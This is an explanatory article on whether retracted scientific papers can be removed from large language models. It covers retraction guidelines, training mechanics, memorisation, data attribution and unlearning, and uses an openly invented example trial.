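# Whether a retracted scientific paper can be removed from a large language model

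## What retraction means and what "removed" could mean

A retraction is a journal's formal statement that readers should no longer rely on a paper it has published. A large language model is a program that generates text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and developers build it by training it on an enormous collection of writing that includes scientific papers. Journals retract some of these papers after the model has been trained, and by then a search tool that works with the model may also hold a copy. Whether the paper can be removed is a much newer problem than retraction, and "removed" could mean several different things.

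### What a journal does when it retracts a paper

Many journals follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a British charity that advises editors and publishers. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) define retraction as a way to correct the literature and alert readers to articles so seriously flawed that nobody can rely on their findings. The flaw may come from an honest mistake or from misconduct. COPE states explicitly that retraction is not meant to punish authors.

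Unreliable findings are only one ground for retraction. Under the previous version of COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), editors could also consider retracting a paper for plagiarism, publishing the same findings twice without disclosure, using data without permission, copyright infringement, unethical research, manipulated peer review or hiding a major competing interest. According to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions and runs a public database of them, the 2025 version adds papers whose authorship nobody can verify, papers that involved AI without disclosing it, and the products of paper mills, which are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell places on the author list. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* also lists systematic reviews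 whose conclusions rest on work that a journal has since corrected or retracted.

The variety of grounds matters for language models because a retracted paper's findings can be correct. A plagiarised paper repeats findings that someone else published properly, so erasing them from a model would damage what it had learned from the original. Even when a paper is retracted for fraud, the notice may not address its findings. Under the 2025 guidance, when a publisher retracts hundreds of papers in a batch, each notice should state that the publisher found coordinated manipulation and that the article belongs to the affected group. Some authors in such a group may have had no part in the fraud, and COPE now recommends offering them a new review before the notices are published.

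Retractions of this kind are common. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI classified 43% of the retractions of 2025 as mainly due to compromised peer review or paper mills, 23% to manipulated citations and 15% to manipulated images or data. These shares are rough because most notices give several reasons and MDPI's staff had to choose the most serious. Still, in a large share of retractions, the journal has withdrawn its assurance that the work is sound without showing that any particular finding is false.

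Editors can also take milder measures than retraction. They correct a small error that doesn't change the conclusions, and they publish an expression of concern when doubts are credible but the evidence is inconclusive. Sometimes they retract a flawed paper and publish a corrected version at the same time, as the *New England Journal of Medicine* did in 2018 with a trial of the Mediterranean diet. A paper's status can therefore change more than once, and one version can be retracted while another with much the same text remains valid.

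A retraction normally deletes nothing. The 2019 guidelines told journals to keep the article online, with a clear notice of retraction, and to keep it in bibliographic databases, because researchers may already have read and cited it. The notice is published separately and should link to the article, be free to read, give the reason for the retraction, and name who is retracting it. COPE allowed a journal to take the article down only in "extremely limited cases": clear defamation, a violation of privacy, a court order, or a serious risk to public health. Even then, the title and authors' names stay, and the notice has to explain why the text was removed. Concytec's *Integridad Científica para el Sistema Nacional de Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación*, a training course from Peru's science agency that draws on the 2025 guidelines, teaches the same practice.

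Papers marked as retracted continue to circulate. The course reproduces Retraction Watch's November 2025 ranking of the most cited retracted papers. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which started the scare about vaccines and autism, had 644 citations before its retraction in 2010 and 1,115 after it. Many later authors presumably cite it as a scandal, but the count doesn't distinguish them from authors who missed the retraction notice. Other papers in the ranking were rarely cited after retraction, though those retracted in 2024 had had little time to accumulate new citations.

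### How many papers journals retract

Retraction Watch's weekly digest, *Weekend reads*, puts the site's database at over 68,000 retractions. Bradford pointed out in *Rising Retraction Rates* that some entries are corrections, expressions of concern or papers that a journal has reinstated, so the true number is somewhat lower. RetractBASE, an open Spanish database, has more than 130,000 records, but the two totals aren't comparable because RetractBASE lists a retracted paper and its notice as separate records and also includes withdrawn papers.

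RetractBASE counted 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, or about nineteen a day. That was 18.5% fewer than in 2024, though some of the fall may reflect retractions that had not yet reached the databases. (The same report gives 1,473 as the number of publications retracted in 2025. A notice normally covers a single paper, so the two figures are hard to reconcile, and the notice count is safer to use.) The record year was 2023. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account of the strains on journals, reports more than 10,000 retractions for that year, double the figure for 2020. More than 8,000 came from Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley.

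These numbers are small relative to the size of the literature. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology who studies retracted papers, puts the rate at about two papers in every thousand a year, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). Sokolov calls this a measure of "cleanup". It reflects how many problems publishers have dealt with and gives little indication of how many remain. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Bradford that the long rise in retractions is probably due more to the growing number of people looking for bad papers than to increasing misconduct, much as screening turns up more cancer. Journals certainly have a backlog. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had discussed on PubPeer, a website for comments on published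 papers, which found that journals had corrected only 21.5% of them. A developer who managed to remove every retracted paper from a model would still have trained it on an unknown number of papers that deserve retraction.

### Where a paper can sit in an AI system

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "blood" might be one token and "hydroxychloroquine" five or six. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "the drug lowered blood", a well-trained model gives "pressure" a high probability, "sugar" a lower one and "Tuesday" almost none. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

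The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights: a fixed set of numbers, many billions of them in a large model. If θ stands for all the parameters together and *x*₁, *x*₂, … for the tokens of a text, then the model computes

*p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; θ),

the probability of token number *t* given all the tokens before it. Training is the process that sets θ. The training software works through a large collection of texts, the training corpus, and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the token which really did come next receives a higher probability. Developers usually follow this with further training on conversations and tasks, but most of what a model can state about science comes from predicting the next token in ordinary text.

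After training, the developer can delete the corpus and the model will work just the same. Its parameters contain no separate entry for any paper. A typical article is also a tiny share of the corpus. It might have 8,000 tokens, which is less than a billionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus, a realistic size for a large model.

Every corpus has a cut-off date, after which the developer added no more text. Retractions often come later, because journals can be very slow. *Nature* published a famous paper on adult stem cells in 2002 and retracted it in 2024. By then, other papers had cited it 4,491 times, according to the ranking that Concytec reproduces. A model with a 2023 cut-off could have been trained on the paper and thousands of texts that relied on it, but not on the retraction notice. A later cut-off only partly helps, because the notice is a separate document, and a corpus can easily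 contain an old copy of the paper, downloaded before the journal marked it as retracted, with nothing to connect the two.

An AI search tool can also store a paper in its index, a searchable collection of documents separate from the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the tool searches the index and copies the most relevant passages into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. The passages affect that one answer but don't change the parameters. A paper can be in the index without being in the model's training corpus, or the reverse, but a well-known paper is likely to be in both.

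### Four meanings of "removed"

Someone who asks for the removal of a retracted paper could be asking for any of these:

1. **The stored copy is gone.** The company has deleted the paper's text from its index, its corpus and any other files it keeps.
2. **The influence is undone.** The parameters are what they would have been if training had never used the paper's text.
3. **The claim is gone.** The model no longer holds what the paper asserted, whichever text it came from.
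4. **The system gives no unmarked use.** The paper may still be there, but the system never relies on it without a warning that a journal has retracted it.

An invented example shows how much these differ. In 2022 a journal publishes the Harlow trial, in which 212 migraine patients took an extract of sea buckthorn and had 41% fewer attacks. Two review articles and a few dozen health websites repeat the figure. In 2024 a company trains a model on a corpus that includes the trial and most of those pages, and also adds the trial to its search tool's index. A year later the journal learns that the lead author made up the data, and retracts the paper.

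If the company only deletes the trial from its index and stored corpus, it removes the copy but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The trial's influence therefore remains, and a user who asks about herbal treatments for migraine can still get the 41% figure with no warning.

The company might train a new model from scratch on the same corpus without the trial, though this is expensive. The trial's text then plays no part in shaping the new parameters, so its influence is removed as completely as possible. The claim remains, because the reviews and health websites still in the corpus all repeat the 41% figure. The stored copy also remains unless someone clears the index.

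A claim can also be absent from a model while the influence persists, even if nobody removed the claim. If no other text had repeated the finding, a model trained on the trial's text once among trillions of tokens might never have become able to reproduce the number. Training would still have adjusted the model's parameters in response to that text, and in the strict sense that influence would remain.

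The company could instead leave the file, the parameters and the claim alone, and add software that checks every answer against a list of retracted papers and inserts a warning whenever the Harlow finding comes up. If the software works, users never see the finding without a warning, although nothing has been removed from the system. Conversely, a company could delete its copies, retrain without the trial and strip out every page that repeated the figure, but its search tool could still find an old copy on the live web, on the lead author's university page, and quote it as good evidence.

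"Influence" has to mean the influence of the paper's own text, because every review and news story about the Harlow trial is also, in a looser sense, an effect of the trial, and nobody could trace them all. Losing the claim is not always an improvement. If a patient has read about sea buckthorn elsewhere and asks a chatbot about it, the answer "a journal retracted that trial because the data were fabricated" is more useful than an answer from a model with no trace of the trial. Journals keep retracted papers visible for much the same reason. Of the four meanings, the one about warnings is closest to what a retraction does in print.

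### The claim that removal is impossible

In *Artificial intelligence and retracted science*, a short working draft from August 2024, Nguyen and Vuong of Phenikaa University in Hanoi wrote that a paper used as training data "cannot be removed from the model's knowledge base" once training is complete. They were reacting to news that large academic publishers had begun to sell AI companies access to their journals, including Wiley, whose subsidiary Hindawi had just gone through mass retractions. Nguyen and Vuong accepted that developers can use retraction notices to exclude papers before training. They worried about papers that look sound at the time of training but are retracted later, and asked what mechanisms or principles developers could apply to them.

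They gave no argument for the claim and cited no machine-learning research in support of it. The phrase "knowledge base" is also a loose fit, since it suggests a store with separate entries. That describes an index well and a set of parameters badly. The claim is plausible enough to deserve a proper case, though, and a defender could build one from five premises:

1. Training mixes a paper's effect into parameters that every other text in the corpus also shapes.
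2. Nobody can isolate one paper's share of those parameters and subtract it.
3. The only way to remove the paper's effect is therefore to train the model again without it.
4. No developer can afford to retrain a large model for the sake of one paper.
5. Nobody can verify that any cheaper method has worked.

Anyone who accepts all five premises accepts that removal is possible, because the third describes how to do it. Together, the premises imply that no developer will remove a paper at a bearable cost and be able to show that it has done so. That may be as bad in practice as "cannot", but it is a weaker claim, and it depends on costs and methods that can change from year to year.

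The premise about isolating a paper's share describes the state of research, so it could have been true when Nguyen and Vuong wrote and have become false since. Even an imperfect method could weaken it. The premise about cost depends on whether each retraction needs its own training run. With nineteen notices a day, that would mean starting a run about every 75 minutes, which is impractical. But developers train new models anyway, and a single run can leave out every paper retracted since the last one. A critic could reply that this replaces the old model without removing anything from it, and people who still use the old model would have reason to agree.

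Verification is separate from the other four premises. A cheap method might undo a paper's influence without any outsider being able to confirm it, leaving the developer's word as the only evidence. Verification also needs a standard to compare the model against. The obvious candidate is a second model trained without the paper, but under the premise about cost, training one is too expensive.

All five premises concern the influence of the paper's text on the parameters. They do not apply to the copy in an index, which an operator can delete like any other file. They also do not cover findings that other texts have repeated, such as the Harlow trial's 41%. Even full retraining, which is sufficient according to the argument, would not remove such a finding.

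## How one paper changes a model's parameters

The case against removal depends on the premise that nobody can isolate one paper's contribution to a model's parameters. The best way to test this is to follow one paper through a real training run. Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, published the data, code and settings behind its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. The models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the training figures below are for the smaller one.

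### From a PDF to a list of tokens

Suppose the Harlow trial, the invented migraine study, was free to read on a university website in 2024. The institute's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites and paper repositories, without going behind paywalls. A PDF records where characters sit on a page, but often not the order in which to read them. The institute therefore converted the files into running text with the program introduced in *olmOCR* (2025). The program uses a vision model to transcribe an image of each page.

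Filters then cut the collection to 108 million documents by removing text in other languages, near-duplicates, documents with private information, and anything more than 30% tables or 20% numbers. The limit on tables could exclude a trial report with long tables of results. None of the filters that Ettinger and colleagues list checks papers against a record of retractions.

The deduplication software looks for PDFs whose wording is at least 75% similar and keeps one of them. A copy that the journal has stamped as retracted differs from a clean copy by only a few words, so the software would almost certainly treat the two as duplicates, and the stamp doesn't affect which one it keeps. But the institute deduplicated PDFs and web pages separately, so more than one copy of a paper can remain, and a developer who wants to leave the paper out has to find them all. The Harlow trial could remain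 as both a PDF and a page on the journal's website. If the authors had also posted it to arXiv, a preprint server, it could enter a third time through a separate collection of arXiv papers.

Next, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list of about 100,000. Olmo 3's list derives from one that OpenAI made for its own models. A tokenizer of this kind turns the sentence "The patients had 41% fewer attacks." into nine tokens:

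The / patients / had / ␣ / 41 / % / fewer / attacks / .

The token for a word includes the space before it, but the space before a number is a separate token (shown here as ␣). The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the list, which turns the paper into a sequence of whole numbers. The science PDFs in Olmo 3's training mix average about 9,600 tokens, so an 8,000-token paper is not unusual.

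### How often the paper comes up

A document in the collection may be used several times in training or not at all, because developers sample some kinds of text more heavily than others. Ettinger and colleagues give the size of each source before and after sampling. Dividing the size after sampling by the size before gives the average number of times the model trained on a document from that source.

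| Source | Tokens collected | Tokens used in main training stage | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Science PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

Individual documents vary a good deal around these averages. The institute scored web pages for quality and repeated the best up to seven times. To choose the proportions of sources and subjects, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the answers to benchmark questions, and estimated which mixture would do best. A paper's weight therefore depends mostly on its subject and the collection it came from, so a fabricated trial in the PDF collection gets the same weight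 as a sound one on the same subject.

Two shorter stages followed the main one. The first, of 100 billion tokens, drew partly on a higher-quality subset of the PDFs, and the second, of 50 billion, concentrated on long documents. A paper can appear again in either stage. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the Harlow trial appeared only once, in the main stage of 5.93 trillion tokens. Its 8,000 tokens are then about one part in 740 million of that stage.

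### The loss, the gradient and the update

The main stage took about 1.4 million steps. At each step the software takes a batch of text, which for Olmo 3 is 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 4,194,304 tokens in all. The Harlow trial makes up 0.19% of its batch. (Training software commonly joins documents end to end before cutting them into sequences, so a paper can straddle two. Assume that this one doesn't.)

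The software turns the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in the batch into a penalty, the loss. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives the usual definition, which for a text *x* of *L* tokens is

ℓ(*x*; θ) = −(1/*L*) · Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; θ).

The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the right token is "41" and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the sum. It would add 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and nothing at a probability of 1.

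The software then works out, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. The list of these slopes, one per parameter, is the gradient, written ∇ℓ. Moving every parameter a little way against its slope lowers the loss, which means that the text in the batch becomes more probable. In its simplest form the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ · (1/*N*) · Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θₖ).

Here θₖ is the full set of parameters before step *k*, and θₖ₊₁ is the set after it. *N* is the number of tokens in the batch. ∇ℓᵢ(θₖ) is the gradient of the loss on token *i* at the current parameters, and Σᵢ sums these gradients over the batch. The learning rate, ηₖ, is a small number that sets how far the parameters move.

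The paper's contribution to the step is the learning rate times 8,000/4,194,304 times the average gradient over its tokens. Olmo 3's learning rate peaks at 0.0003, so the gradient is multiplied by about 0.00000057. If a parameter has a value of 0.02 and a slope of 0.5 on this paper, the paper changes it to 0.0199997. The software makes similar changes, some larger and some smaller, to billions of parameters at once. By the end of the main stage, the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, so the same paper would move the parameters a tenth as far.

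In practice, developers normally use Adam, a version of the rule that also divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Olmo 3's software also shrinks the gradient of a whole batch when it exceeds a set length. Both adjustments make the Harlow trial's effect on the parameters depend on the other documents in its batch, and Adam makes it depend on earlier batches as well.

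### Why nobody can subtract the update later

A developer could still record how much the paper changed each parameter during its training step. For 7 billion parameters at four bytes each, the record would be 28 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But subtracting those changes after training would not give the parameters the model would have had without the paper. An example with two parameters is enough to show why.

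The model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. It receives two numbers, *u* and *v*, and predicts *a*·*u* + *b*·*v*. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.5, each step adds half the error times *u* to *a*, and half the error times *v* to *b*.

The "paper" has *u* = 1, *v* = 0 and a correct answer of 2. The model predicts 0, so the error is 2 and *a* rises by 1, which makes the parameters (1, 0). A later document has *u* = 1, *v* = 1 and the same correct answer. The model now predicts 1, so the error is 1 and both parameters rise by 0.5, to (1.5, 0.5).

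Without the paper, the model's parameters would have been (0, 0) when it trained on the later document. The error would have been 2, and both parameters would have risen by 1.

| Model | *a* | *b* | Prediction for the later document (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Trained on both, paper's update subtracted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Never trained on the paper | 1 | 1 | 2 |

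Subtraction leaves a model that matches neither of the others and gets the later document wrong. The paper made the error on the later document smaller, which made the later step smaller too. The paper therefore affected *b*, although its own update never touched *b*. The correct adjustment would be to subtract 0.5 from *a* and add 0.5 to *b*. The obvious way to find that adjustment is to rerun the later step without the paper, which is easy when there is only one later step. If the Harlow trial came up halfway through Olmo 3's main stage, about 700,000 steps followed it, and rerunning them all would mean retraining the model from that point.

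Subtraction works if the model trains on the paper last. The other document first takes the parameters to (1, 1), the paper then takes them to (1.5, 1), and subtracting the paper's update of 0.5 from the first parameter restores (1, 1) exactly. The parameters after training on both documents also depend on which came first.

Training order also matters in real models. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) took Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained copies of each on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then applied the same procedure to every copy to try to undo the training on one dataset. The copies diverged within a few steps, and the loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% depending on the order. A procedure that uses only the data to be removed has no information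 about that order, so it cannot bring every copy to the same retrained result. This is strong evidence against simple reversal, but it does not rule out procedures that also use the rest of the corpus or that developers prepare for during training.

### Memorised text and learned knowledge

The effect of training on a text once fades. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment that inserted new facts into the training data of OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the same family. The probability the model assigned to a fact jumped immediately after the batch containing it, then declined as training continued without it. The jump was largest for the exact wording, smaller for the same fact in other words, and smallest for questions that required combining facts. A model retains a fact when it appears often enough for the gains to exceed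 the losses between appearances.

Reciting a paper is therefore different from knowing what it found. A model has memorised the Harlow trial verbatim if it can continue a passage from it word for word. It has learned the finding if it can answer a question about sea buckthorn in its own phrasing, and it could do that without being able to reproduce a single sentence. A third measure comes closer to what the paper changed. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, give a formal version of counterfactual memorisation, which is roughly

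memorisation of *x* = average score on *x* after training with *x* − average score on *x* after training with another text in its place.

The score can be, for instance, the probability the model assigns to the words of *x*. The difference can be positive even if no prompt makes the model reproduce the text.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the most a model can memorise by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by storing them. The amount stored grew with the amount of data until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised this limit by less than a tenth.

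At 3.6 bits per parameter, Olmo 3's 7 billion parameters can hold about 3 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 5.93 trillion training tokens, that leaves about 34 bits for an 8,000-token paper, enough for four letters of plain text. Even after strong compression, the paper would need roughly 20,000 bits. The calculation is crude, because models don't divide their capacity evenly and Morris and colleagues measured the ceiling on models with at most 20 million parameters. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), published estimates range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 with random labels. Even at 4 bits, the model would have far too little capacity to store every paper whole. A finding needs far fewer bits than a paper. A percentage from 0 to 99 takes less than seven, though the model also has to connect it with the right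 drug and disease.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text from which they had removed all duplicates. When the training set was small, the models could complete every passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, their success rate fell to the rate they achieved on text they had never trained on. At that point, a correct completion showed that the passage was predictable, not that the model had memorised it. For example, any model trained on medical papers can finish "All patients gave written informed", so doing so is not evidence that it memorised the Harlow trial.

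In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how repetition changes memorisation. They trained pairs of otherwise identical models, adding passages, biographies and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences in memorisation could come only from repetition and chance. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

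A single insertion into 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on some of the test questions, including trivia. For Wikipedia passages, four insertions measurably raised the probability that the larger model gave to the text, but the model showed no extra tendency to continue a passage word for word until there were sixteen. Larger models memorised after fewer repetitions. With five times as much other text, the same number of repetitions produced weaker memorisation, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the corpus.

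If that relation were strictly proportional, one appearance in Wei and colleagues' smaller corpus would correspond to about 59 in Olmo 3's. That number is a guess because they tested only two corpus sizes, but it is clear that a text must appear more often in a larger corpus to have the same effect. An obscure paper that appeared once has probably left no recoverable text in the model, while a famous one with copies on many sites may well have left some.

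How well a model memorises a text also depends on when in training the text appears. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Texts from the last quarter were memorised more strongly than texts spread over the whole run. The texts from the first quarter had still changed the parameters that every later step started from, as in the two-parameter example.

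Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies. These models could still supply the personal details, and when the prompt contained only a name, the larger one did better at high repetition than the model trained on identical copies. That matters for scientific papers, because deduplication removes identical copies and leaves paraphrases alone. Olmo 3's developers even cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across web pages, which would catch most copies of an abstract. A news story that gives the 41% in its own words would get through. (Variation isn't always so effective. A model trained on paraphrased exam questions failed to answer the originals.)

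### Where a fact sits

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result one token at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find where in this stack a model stores facts. They gave a model a sentence about a landmark or a person and scrambled its internal representation of the name, so that the model no longer completed the sentence correctly. They then restored the internal values one place at a time. Restoring the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the name, helped most in recovering the right answer. They could also make the model state a different fact by editing the feed-forward weights in those layers.

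*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) showed that the layers where this test places a fact are a poor guide to the layers where an edit works best. The test shows which parts of the model matter when it recalls a fact, but doesn't show that the fact is stored only there.

Even knowing exactly where a model stores each fact would not show which documents taught it that fact. Training on the Harlow trial changed the parameters so that the model gave "41" a higher probability in sentences about sea buckthorn and migraine. Training on each review and website that repeated the figure did the same. The parameters hold only the sum of these changes, and nobody can tell from the sum what each document contributed, just as nobody can tell from the number 7 whether someone added 3 and 4 or 5 and 2. The trial also changed parameters unrelated to sea buckthorn, such as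 those that help predict how a paper describes a placebo. Erasing the figure from the parameters that store it would therefore also remove what the model learned from the reviews, and would leave the trial's other effects in place.

A model can memorise some details of a document without memorising others. Wei and colleagues found this with biographies, and the results differed for occupations, email addresses and identification codes.

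### Matching an answer to the training text

If the source of a fact can't be identified from the parameters, it might still be found by searching the training data. OLMoTrace, also from the Allen Institute, compares a model's answer with everything the model trained on. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the previous generation of the institute's models, whose training data comes to 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about four and a half seconds per answer.

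OLMoTrace is fast because it searches an index built in advance. The index treats every position in the corpus as the start of a string that runs to the end of the corpus, and lists these strings in alphabetical order. Strings that begin with the same phrase are next to one another, so the software can find every occurrence of a phrase in a few dozen comparisons. For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace looks up the longest run of tokens starting there that also appears in the corpus. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps those made up of the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

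The results are often fragments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows a short biography of Celine Dion broken into pieces such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", each with its own matches. Rewording also defeats the method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Beyond about 15 tokens, it fell far behind a rival method because each new name interrupted the match. The same problem arises when a model paraphrases a finding. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating a match as the cause of the model's answer.

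For a single paper, the index behind OLMoTrace is more useful when the search starts from the paper instead of the model's output. Someone can take a long, distinctive sentence from the Harlow trial and search the corpus for it. A hit shows that the sentence was in the training data, and the document around it shows whether it came from the trial or from a text that quoted it. A miss is weaker evidence, since an error in converting the PDF could have altered the sentence. The search requires access to the corpus, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. They have to rely on membership inference, an attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its corpus.

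### Estimating a paper's influence

Influence functions address the causal question that text matching leaves open: how would the model's answer change if training had left out this document? Computing that exactly would take one retraining per document. An influence function estimates it from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

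*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*).

*z* is the training document, say the Harlow trial, and *z*′ is the answer under investigation, say "Sea buckthorn reduces migraine attacks by 41%". ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*z*′) are the gradients of the loss on each, calculated at the final parameters. The raised ᵀ means that the two gradients are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up, after *H*⁻¹ has adjusted one of them. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how each entry in the gradient changes as each parameter changes, averaged over the whole corpus. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, gives less weight to parameter changes that would raise the loss more on the other documents. A positive result means that without the trial the model would have given the answer a lower probability.

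For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* has 49 quintillion entries, too many to compute in full, so researchers use simplified versions. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, but large models stop well short of that point. And because the formula considers one document at a time, it can miss the combined effect of several. If the trial and two reviews all give the 41% figure, leaving out any one of them might change almost nothing, so all three could score close to zero even though they are the model's only sources for the number. Sindlinger and colleagues mention methods that follow the sequence of training updates. These would deal more directly with the problem in the two-parameter example, but they don't yet scale well to many questions.

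To test whether the estimates are meaningful, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia and then again on a filtered copy. For each fact that the first model had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, as well as sentences that mentioned only one, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on facts with reasonable support in the corpus fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

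That small drop is the net result of larger losses and gains. The first model knew about 660 of the facts, and the filtered model lost 261 of them while getting some others right for the first time. The filtered model still knew about 400 of those 660, or three in five, after the deletion of nearly every sentence that could have stated them. Some sentences will have slipped through the filter, because texts refer to the same thing in many ways. The model may also have inferred some answers from related facts or from general patterns. Either way, its knowledge of many facts did not depend on any single document, or even on a set of documents that could be found.

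For the facts that did disappear, the researchers checked whether influence functions identified the deleted sentences. Among the ten top-ranked sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Some of these rankings are errors, because the researchers scaled the scores in a way that favoured very short sentences. Others may be accurate, if models do learn facts from scattered hints. In a related experiment on grammar, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, deleted top-ranked sentences that didn't contain the construction under study and retrained. Accuracy fell further than when they deleted the same number at random, so the rankings did identify groups of sentences that mattered. Checking the rankings by retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time, even with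 small models.

An influence score can therefore suggest that the Harlow trial mattered more to an answer than some other paper did, but a score near zero is poor evidence that the trial had no effect. The choice of method also matters, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A company that wanted to show that a retracted paper had left no trace in its model would have several methods to choose from.

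## Why the paper and its claims are separate targets

An influence score near zero can also be accurate, even when the model confidently repeats the paper's finding. If forty other texts repeat the Harlow trial's 41% figure, a model trained without the trial will answer questions about sea buckthorn almost the same way as one trained with it. The company could then truthfully report that the paper has no measurable effect on the answer, even though a patient would still get the made-up number.

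### Deleting a record and erasing its content

Che and colleagues distinguish two requests that are easy to confuse. Record deletion asks a developer to remove the influence of a particular training text, so it only makes sense if that text was in the corpus. Content erasure asks that nobody be able to recover a given string from the model, however the model came to hold it. The checks that developers run in practice test for erasure: they prompt the model and look for the content in its output. (Such a check can pass a model that still gives up the string to a different prompt.)

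Record deletion corresponds to undoing a paper's influence, as defined earlier. Content erasure is close to removing the paper's claim but narrower, because it concerns one exact string, while removing the claim requires removing every wording of it. For example, "Sea buckthorn cut migraine attacks by two fifths" makes the same claim as the Harlow trial, though the two may not share a single phrase.

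A developer can satisfy either request without satisfying the other. Retraining the model without the trial deletes the record but leaves the 41% figure in place. Training the model never to mention sea buckthorn and migraine together might erase the content, but the trial's other effects on the model would remain.

### How influence falls to zero

The earlier formula for counterfactual memorisation measures a text's effect on the model's predictions of that same text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) also measures its effect on other texts. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, write this as

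*I*(*x* ⇒ *y*) = average loss on *y* without *x* − average loss on *y* with *x*.

Here *x* is the training text, such as the Harlow trial, and *y* is the test text, such as "Sea buckthorn reduces migraine attacks by 41%". Each average is over many models trained on different random selections of the other data. A positive result means that training on *x* made *y* more probable.

A toy model shows how repetition affects this number. Suppose the model starts by giving each whole percentage from 0 to 99 a probability of 0.01, and these starting probabilities carry as much weight as ten texts. After training on *k* texts that contain the figure 41%, it gives 41% a probability of (*k* + 0.1)/(*k* + 10).

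| Other texts that give 41% | Probability without the trial | Probability with the trial | Trial's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.293 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.802 | 0.806 | 0.005 |

With forty other sources, the trial's influence is nearly 500 times smaller than when it is the only source, although the model is eight times as likely to give the fabricated figure. Language models don't count texts this way, but the arithmetic holds for any learner that gains less from each additional repetition.

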